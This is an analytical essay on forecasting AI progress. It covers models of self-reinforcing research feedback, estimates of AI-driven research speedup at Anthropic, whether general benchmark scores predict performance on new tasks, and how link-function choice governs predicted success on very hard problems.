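Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further improvement in A has no effect until the developer gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many improvements that work at large scale only because they were scaling up, and might have found other kinds if compute had been fixed. If so, we can learn little from past data about what would happen when compute growth slows.

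### Growth that feeds on itself

If AI does some of the research, algorithmic progress depends on capability, and capability depends on algorithmic progress. The simplest model of this loop is Ord's power-law growth equation, with A now standing for capability:

dA/dt = A^r

A more capable AI does more research, which raises the exponent r, but the easiest improvements come first, which lowers it. The table shows the results when A starts at 1.

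| r | t = 0.2 | t = 1 | t = 1.9 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 4 | 400 | infinite |

The first column shows why it is hard to estimate r from early data. At t = 0.2, the slowest and fastest curves differ by about 2%, and no general score is nearly that precise. By t = 2, the slowest has reached 4 and the fastest has gone to infinity.

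*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supplies a case between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity:

dA/dt = A·ln A

This equation produces no growth if A starts at 1, because ln 1 is 0, so this example starts at 2. At t = 2, A has reached 167, compared with 15 for ordinary exponential growth. The curve with r = 1.5 would have reached infinity at t = 1.41. Under A·ln A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A stays finite at all times. The equation could describe a population of A AI researchers in which each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings, in proportion to ln A.

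That case is less special than it looks, because research happens in rounds, and a new model can't help with the next round until someone has trained it. Suppose each round takes one unit of time and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. The smooth equation dA/dt = A², also starting from 1, reaches infinity at t = 1, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. With rounds of fixed length, growth of this kind is finite at every date, however fast it becomes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats faster-than-exponential growth without an infinity as the normal outcome of strong feedback.

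The paper also suggests how such growth might end. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, each round of research gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter, because training and experiments take time, and growth settles into a new, faster exponential. Then improvements run out and the curve levels off. A forecaster with data from only one phase could fit a curve to that data very well and still be wrong about the next phase.

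Feedback may also speed up only one part of the work. Suppose that training has two necessary steps, each of which uses half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

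### The exponent depends on the unit

Relabelling the axis changes r along with the shape of the curve. Take exponential growth, dA/dt = A, and define a new score B = ln A. The rule for changing variables gives

dB/dt = (1/A) · dA/dt = 1

B grows in a straight line, so r has fallen from 1 to 0. In the intermediate case, dA/dt = A·ln A becomes dB/dt = B, which is exponential growth. So a forecaster who uses A and one who uses B could agree about every model and release date and still disagree about whether returns to research are increasing.

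Chess engines' Elo ratings, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same engines have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

Taking logarithms can't remove an infinity, however. If A exceeds every finite number before some date, so does ln A. The claim that capability will reach infinity therefore depends less on the choice of units than the claim that growth is exponential. But a score can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If its accuracy reaches 100%, that time becomes infinite, though the system has only learned to do one kind of task perfectly. The paper puts METR's time horizon in much the same category.

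Many economists avoid the problem by letting A stand for efficiency. Efficiency has a natural unit, since a method that needs half as much compute for the same result is twice as efficient, so r could be measured. But the model then describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour without determining how much more capable the AI becomes. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that is good at work that is hard to grade.

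### How strong is the feedback now?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can show how capable models are but not how much they speed up the development of the next ones, and argues that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues used the little that companies had published by September 2026 to estimate whether the feedback from better models to faster AI development was strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no growth in human staff or compute.

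The first of the three parts of their calculation is how much research it takes to keep efficiency growing. They assume that efficiency, research staff and the compute used for experiments all triple each year. On these assumptions, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. Industries from farming to semiconductors also need more and more research to keep progress steady, and the problem is often worse there.

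To convert efficiency into capability, they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. With their slope of 6.5, each doubling adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 ECI points.

The last part is how much each ECI point adds to research effort. To sustain an acceleration, the 4.5 extra points have to at least double research effort, which requires slightly more than 15% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by slightly more than 15%.

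To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by less than half, well short of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

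The fourfold figure is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times, which would be under 3% per point. And making employees faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor, since research also needs compute for experiments.

But other inputs could be wrong in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, not 3. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%, which would reverse the conclusion. However, combining such fast progress with a slope of 6.5 implies that the ECI rises by about 25 points a year, and it has actually risen by about 15. Reducing the slope to match the actual rise gives a threshold of about 12%, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

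The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the first 8 of those 16 points made no difference to research and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Using Redwood Research's guess for the gain instead, it would be under 6%. Whether the figure exceeds the threshold therefore depends heavily on how much faster AI makes researchers, and the best public evidence on that is employees' opinions. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

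### Is Anthropic already moving twice as fast?

Anthropic has set a related threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Zvi reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and that the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7.

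METR's investigation then estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Infobae explains that the estimate is higher than the earlier 1.7 because it includes new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The rise therefore doesn't mean that progress sped up further between the two estimates.

This range includes values above and below two, so METR's result neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's statement in August. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with the company's own analysis, including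 where it stands relative to the threshold.

The cause of the acceleration matters more than the exact figure for predicting the shape of the curve. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doesn't think they explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If correct, this would be the most direct evidence of feedback so far, but the estimate is a judgement that rests largely on the evidence Anthropic removed.

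If compute kept growing at its old rate, the other sources of progress must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. On the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, compute normally supplies somewhat over half of each year's gain in capability. For the total gain to be 1.9 times as large with compute's contribution unchanged, everything else would have to improve about three times as fast. Anthropic's split could be different, but any reasonable split implies a large change in algorithms, data or training methods.

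The employees' own estimates are even higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast just because its employees feel 12 times as productive. Still, the comparison shows that little can be concluded from the fourfold figure in the September calculation.

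Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. If AI doubles the speed of research once and then gives no further help, progress stays twice as fast as long as staff and compute keep growing as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this distinction mathematically. In its model, progress can be rapid without self-amplification, which can also begin before any acceleration is visible. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole industry self-amplifying when no single company is. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each new model adds to research and how quickly further progress gets harder, because the slope of a capability curve isn't enough to distinguish them.

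METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident and that its view had changed several times. Anthropic removed that analysis too.

### The case that the loop is weak

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 leads to a similar answer. Put into the calculation above, it gives just under 3%, and the 15% threshold is a little over five times that.

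Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little AI can do alone. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on the company's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes. Extrapolating from the ECI and METR's chart would put that length at about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times as long. Naam also notes that Anthropic's chart of its research included no work that AI had completed on its own.

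He admits that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's staff may also give their agents harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But 16 times is a big gap, and good evidence that fully automated research was not close in July.

It is much weaker evidence against feedback. A researcher who has to rescue an agent every half hour may still finish in a day what used to take two. At Anthropic, METR found that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. Naam also wrote before METR's report, when he could say there was no sign yet of faster progress.

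Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make an economic version of the sceptical case, which Noahpinion describes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They find that progress has accelerated but that each further gain has required more research spending, and their model suggests that new ideas in AI are getting harder to find. This is probably true, and it is why Cunningham and colleagues have a threshold. It doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on, because more capable models might add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel takes the other side, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving famous problems in about three years, and that both fields reward persistence.

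The shape may also differ between kinds of work. Finding faster algorithms requires skills that AI companies can train cheaply, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate these "narrow" capabilities from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and they think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow ones in the near term. If so, a general score made mostly of checkable tasks could accelerate sharply while performance on other work continued on its earlier trend.

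## Do general scores predict performance on tasks they were not built from?

Performance on different tasks has mostly moved together so far, though it would have to diverge for a general score to speed up while other work stayed on its old trend. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a general score is a fairly good guide to which of two models will do better on a new task. It is a much poorer guide to which questions a particular model will get right. Recent studies tested such predictions on tasks that differed from those used to fit them but were not chosen to be harder, so we can learn little from these studies about very hard problems.

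### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

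Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would score below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so two benchmarks that include both will rank that pair the same way even if they measure different skills. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Predicting which of two models from the same month will do better is therefore harder than a correlation of 0.73 suggests.

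### How much a single factor explains

A common factor is a single quantity that accounts for the tendency of scores to rise and fall together. Researchers often look for one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that this sum captures is

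share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that agree perfectly would give 100%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component captured 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks. He compares this with people's scores on batteries of mental tests, where the first component, which psychologists call g for general intelligence, typically captures 40% to 60%. Larger analyses of AI models gave lower figures. They include a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses the data behind the ECI.

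| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | dozens | about half |
| Psychologists' test batteries | people | varies | 40–60% |

These shares don't show that ability is more unified in AI models than in people. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 52.5% for twenty, so ability looks more unified when fewer tests are used. The shares also depend on which models are included. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of open models, and warns that many are slightly altered versions of a few base models. Treating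 them all as independent overstates the precision of the results and biases them towards the largest model families.

Even the number of factors can depend on the units used for the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. With raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. After he converted the percentages to a scale based on log-odds, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Kearns had suspected that the single dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, but adding size to the converted version barely changed these figures, so most of the difference came from the conversion.

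Hardy and colleagues concluded that one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best describes the leaderboard. They tested several descriptions on answers they had held back, using AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The general factor alone scored 0.90, and adding the benchmark factors raised that to 0.95. A single number therefore predicts answers well, at least on benchmarks that the fit already covers.

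### One ability or similar training

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Similarly, pupils with twelve years of school do better than pupils with six in both French and chemistry because schools teach both, even if learning French does nothing for their chemistry.

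Benchmark scores look about the same whether a model has one general ability or many separate ones, but performance on new tasks would differ. If there is one general ability, a model with a higher general score should do better even on a task that no developer has thought of. If the abilities are separate, it will do better only after someone has trained it on something similar.

There is some evidence for each. Early language models got better at many language tasks just by learning to predict text, which is what a deep ability would produce. But Epoch AI also found a second, smaller component in its data that favours computer-based tasks with many steps over vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If improving at coding had made models equally better at everything, this component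 shouldn't exist. However, the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence.

Krakauer adds that nearly all language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together. Model size also explains part of the correlation between tasks. In Kearns's data, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. The remaining 0.48 could come from a shared ability or from better training data, and leaderboard scores can't separate the two.

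Krakauer also argues that the common factor has been weakening as developers specialise their models for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component, his measure of that factor, accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have captured at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and there is too little data to confirm a decline.

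### Splitting the ECI into four abilities

Including people in the comparison makes the case for more than one ability much stronger. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single ability scale can't explain this pattern, because it would have to rank people above those models on both tests or below them on both.

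An extension of the ECI from the late summer of 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Leaving aside the correction for guessing, the formula is

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty

Each θ is an ability, and each a is a weight that shows how much an ability counts on a given benchmark. The weights came from the fit, and the researchers then named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

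| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above the average person, below experts |
| scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | about level with a skilled generalist |
| older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unknown, since no leading model has taken these tests |

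The lead in science partly reflects how much information the models retain. Skilled generalists scored 22% on the hardest version of GPQA, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and specialists do well only in their own field.

The four abilities are less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated fits at first produced different sets of abilities. The fits settled on one set only after they included the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

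The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. However, the fit already included other scores from the same benchmarks, and some of the left-out scores were from people, whose results a single scale can't match. This is good evidence that people and models have different ability profiles, but it doesn't show that four numbers would predict performance on a new kind of task.

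The formula also adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Suppose a problem has two parts, and a model has a 90% chance of solving one and a 10% chance of solving the other. The log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2, which add up to zero, or a 50% chance of success. If the problem requires both parts, the chance is only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The makers tried a version that multiplies the chances, but it failed to converge on an answer. An average across abilities may therefore far overestimate the chance of solving problems that need several abilities at once, and the existing data isn't enough to correct this.

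### Predicting tasks that were left out

The direct way to test a general score is to hide a task, estimate the models' abilities from the other tasks, and predict the hidden results. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues did this with what they called observational scaling laws. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few capability numbers, then fitted a curve from those numbers to performance on the hidden task.

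Kearns compared that method with his own, which allows for errors specific to each task and for the effect of model size. He hid each of his 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to estimate how scores on it depend on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This tested extrapolation to different tasks and stronger models, but not to harder tasks.

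| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| model size alone | 3.56 |
| observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Kearns's method | 1.16 |

Predictions from other benchmark scores were clearly better than predictions from size alone. The difference between the two better methods was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task, which lists what a person did during a day and asks when they were free. Errors also varied widely by task. With Kearns's method, they ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for the task about when a person was free. A forecaster would not have known in advance whether the error on a new task would be small or large. Both methods also needed results on the new task from thousands of weaker models, which nobody has for a problem that every model fails.

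In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to predict performance on new questions without using any results from those questions. They listed 35 abilities used in mathematics, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model labeled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a sample. They then estimated the abilities of 41 models on one benchmark and predicted which questions each model would get right on another, for all six ordered pairs of three mathematics benchmarks. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.81 in their main results, though their abstract gives an upper value of 0.86.

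Zhang and colleagues report that predictions from a single score had an AUC of exactly 0.50. This follows from their set-up, which gave every unseen question the same difficulty, so a method with only one ability predicted the same chance of success on all of them and couldn't rank them. A fairer comparison would combine the single score with an estimate of each question's difficulty. The target benchmarks again differed from the source in their mix of skills, and they weren't chosen to be harder. Each pair of benchmarks was used in both directions, so if the target was harder than the source in one direction, it was easier in the other.

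AUC also ignores the level of the predictions, which is what we want to know for very hard problems. Suppose the predicted chances on three questions are 90%, 70% and 50%, and the true chances are 9%, 3% and 1%. The first prediction is ten times too high and the last is fifty times too high, but the AUC would be no worse than if the predictions were exactly right, because the order is correct.

A related weakness is that the labels record whether a question needs algebra but not how much, so a schoolbook equation and an open problem could get the same labels. One proposal is to rate how much of each ability a question demands, on scales that all benchmarks share. A forecaster could then rate a new question before any model had tried it, but would still have to assume how success rates decline on questions harder than any in the data.

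### Which model, and which question

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, separated two easily confused predictions: which models will get a given question right, and which questions a given model will get right. Their method converts the text of each question into numbers, learns how these relate to the models' successes, and applies the result to new questions. They tested it on 11 sets of questions, ranging from Wikipedia facts to mathematics, both within each set and from one set to another.

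Within a set, the method worked well both for ranking models and for ranking questions for one model. From one set to another, it could often still rank the models, depending on the two sets, but it mostly lost its ability to rank questions for one model, with AUCs close to 0.5, which is chance level. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUCs, so most models were at or below that level. The new sets were different from the old ones but, again, not designed to be harder.

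Zhang and colleagues ranked questions for a single model much more accurately, probably because all three of their benchmarks covered mathematics and shared the same list of abilities. Moving from Wikipedia facts to mathematics is a much bigger change than moving between those benchmarks. A general score seems to carry over quite well for comparing models, but much less well for predicting what a particular model can do.

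The same distinction applies to the popular complaint that AI has "jagged" intelligence. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, and that benchmarks rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. One of its examples is a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis over three days. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and models did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. The essay's argument fits the results of Shang and colleagues well as a claim about which questions a given model will fail, but it is too strong as a claim about comparing models, because a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too.

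### Do intelligence tests predict useful work?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that tests meant to capture intelligence, such as ARC-AGI, fail to predict performance on practical tasks like answering questions, summarising and coding. In their charts, models that score higher on ARC-AGI don't consistently do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, or on several practical benchmarks. They conclude that evaluators should drop the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks.

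This mismatch is a good reason not to use one puzzle test as a general score, but it is a weaker argument against an index like the ECI, which averages over dozens of benchmarks and gives ARC-AGI no special status. We would expect the mismatch from the four-ability version of the ECI, which puts ARC-AGI and coding work under different abilities. LMArena is also an odd standard for usefulness, because voters can prefer an answer for its style.

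Dhar and colleagues also point out that no average, including the one they recommend, shows how a model's successes are spread over difficulty. Suppose two models both score 50% on a test with ten levels of difficulty. One solves everything in the bottom five levels and nothing above, while the other solves half the questions at every level. On a new test made only of the top levels, the first would score 0% and the second 50%. The average can't predict this difference, so Dhar and colleagues propose measuring the spread as well.

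The ECI cannot represent such a difference. Its formula gives each benchmark a slope but each model only an ability, so two models with the same ECI have the same predicted chance of success on every benchmark, however hard. METR's formula does give each model its own slope, but careless mistakes on short tasks can distort it. The two models in the example are extreme, but even a modest difference in slope would greatly change the predictions for tasks far harder than those in the data.

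### ARC-AGI-3 as an unfamiliar test

Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models weren't trained on. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Famous benchmarks also aren't a fair sample of unusual tasks, because benchmarks attract attention when the best models fail them.

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best-known attempt at such a test, and both difficulties apply to it. It consists of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. The same model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Someone who knew only its general scores would hardly have guessed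 that it would fail almost completely at these games.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same benchmark. General scores wouldn't have predicted this either. The record ECI score had been rising by about 15 points a year, or roughly 9 points in the seven months between the two models. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, 9 points would have raised a score of 0.5% to about 3%. A rise to 62.7% would require a slope about three times as steep. This calculation is crude, because a score of 0.5% is too close to zero to be a good measure of ability and the benchmark's real slope is unknown. Developers could have trained their models on similar games once the format was public, in which case the rise would be an example of the contingent world, where models improve at each new kind of task after someone works on it. But a general ability could also have reached the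 level that these games require, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software that describes the state of the game to the model, records what has happened and carries out the moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

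Changing the harness raised the score by about 6.4 units on the log-odds scale, and going from Opus 4.6 to Astra raised it by about 5.8 on the like-for-like figures. Neither number is precise, because the scores are so near the floor and the ceiling, but the software around the model clearly mattered about as much as seven months of progress in the models.

Astra's score depends on the harness even on a single benchmark, and neither harness gives its one true ability. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the software. The better harness is more useful for predicting what people will be able to do with a model, since they will use the best software they can get. The ECI combines results from many set-ups, so a model's position partly reflects how much effort went into getting good scores from it.

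### Coding scores and working programmers

Coding has some of the best benchmarks and some of the clearest evidence that a model with a high score may not make people more productive. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used tools based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software.

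The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

A simple model makes the two results compatible. Suppose that a task takes t minutes by hand, that the AI succeeds with probability p, and that giving it instructions and checking its work takes c minutes. If it fails, the programmer does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is then

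c + (1 − p)t

This is shorter than t only if c is less than p × t. For an hour-long task and a 62% chance of success, instructing and checking must take less than about 37 minutes. A programmer who knows the project well has a small t, and a project with high standards has a large c, because someone has to check style, documentation and side effects that the benchmark's automatic tests don't cover. These extra requirements may also make p lower than it is on the benchmark. Only p is related to the coding score, so a better score can leave productivity unchanged in one workplace and raise it a lot in another.

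The trial is old for this field, and its result shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools. Programmers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers had started leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain may well have been larger.

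## How does the chance of solving a very hard problem depend on ability?

Nobody knows, and scores on ordinary tasks aren't enough to find out. Several formulas fit those scores almost equally well, but the chances they predict for solving a problem far beyond a model's ability can differ by a factor of 10,000. Thousands of attempts can turn a small chance of success into a good one, but only under conditions that often don't hold. A problem that needs many correct steps in a row can be far harder than any one of its steps.

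### Three curves and one hard problem

Suppose a problem's difficulty is 7 units above a model's ability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that gap is about 33 ECI points, or a little over two years of progress at the recent rate. The logistic curve gives the model a 0.09% chance of solving the problem, but other link functions give very different chances.

It helps to think of the link function as a description of luck. On each attempt, the model performs at its ability plus or minus some luck, and it succeeds if the total exceeds the difficulty. If luck follows a bell curve, the chance of success follows the normal curve, and big strokes of luck are extremely rare. They are more common under the logistic curve, and much more common under the Cauchy curve. With x as ability minus difficulty, the formulas are

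normal: P = Φ(0.627x)

logistic: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Cauchy: P = 1/2 + arctan(0.785x) / π

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The constants give all three curves the same slope at the 50% point.

| Problem is harder than ability by | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit | 26.5% | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| 3 units | 3.0% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
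| 5 units | 0.09% | 0.67% | 7.9% |
| 7 units | 0.0006% | 0.09% | 5.7% |

One unit from the middle, the normal, logistic and Cauchy curves agree to within about 2 percentage points. Researchers would need about 60,000 attempts at problems whose exact difficulty they knew to tell the normal curve from the logistic there. At 7 units below the middle, one success takes an average of about 17 attempts under the Cauchy curve, 1,100 under the logistic and 170,000 under the normal.

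The gain from a better model also depends on the curve. If a new model is 2 units better, its chance of solving this problem rises about 150-fold under the normal curve and 7-fold under the logistic, but only from 5.7% to 7.9% under the Cauchy. Of the three, the normal curve gives today's model the lowest chance but implies the largest proportional gain from a better one.

Statisticians often advise people not to worry much about which curve they choose. That advice is sound for predicting more cases like those in the data, but a very hard problem is unlike those cases. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) conjectures that the usual choices are equivalent for prediction, and notes that most people pick the logistic curve almost automatically, a habit that the probabilist William Feller criticised. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits five models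 to the same data and finds that their predictions are very similar. It also shows that the normal and logistic curves nearly coincide after rescaling by a factor of 1.7, while the Cauchy curve stays much further away. Even with that rescaling, the normal curve gives the hard problem a chance of 0.002%, more than 40 times lower than the logistic curve does.

METR's results show the same thing with real models. When METR replaced its logistic curve with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last, the two predicted held-out results about equally well. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the logistic curve gives a 4.4% chance of completing a task that would take a person a year, or 2,000 working hours. A Weibull curve with the same horizon and the same slope at that horizon gives 0.2%. METR's suite has no tasks nearly that long, so the data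 barely constrain that end of the curve.

We can rule out a little on grounds of plausibility. Under the Cauchy curve, a model would solve a problem 100 units beyond its ability about once in 250 attempts, which is hard to believe of a long proof. A thick-tailed curve like the Cauchy does allow for careless mistakes on easy tasks, but those mistakes aren't evidence of how often a model will stumble on the solution to a hard one. All three curves in the table are symmetric, so they assume that a model is as likely to fail a problem a given distance below its ability as to solve one the same distance above it. There is no good reason to assume this.

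A forecaster also has to estimate how hard an unsolved problem is, and that estimate depends on the link function too. A difficulty of "seven units" is therefore a guess that already assumes one of the curves.

### Trying many times

A chance of 0.09% may be enough if the model can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

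1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.09% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give about a 60% chance of solving the problem at least once. Under the normal curve, it would take about 160,000 attempts to reach the same chance, and under the Cauchy curve only 16.

When p, the chance of success on one attempt, is small, making ten times as many attempts gives nearly ten times the chance of solving the problem. On the logistic curve, this has the same effect as raising ability by 2.3 units, or about 11 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. The attempts must be independent and have the same chance of success, and there must be a reliable way to recognise a right answer. Under these conditions, running the same model ten times improves the chance of solving a hard problem by as much as roughly nine months of AI progress would.

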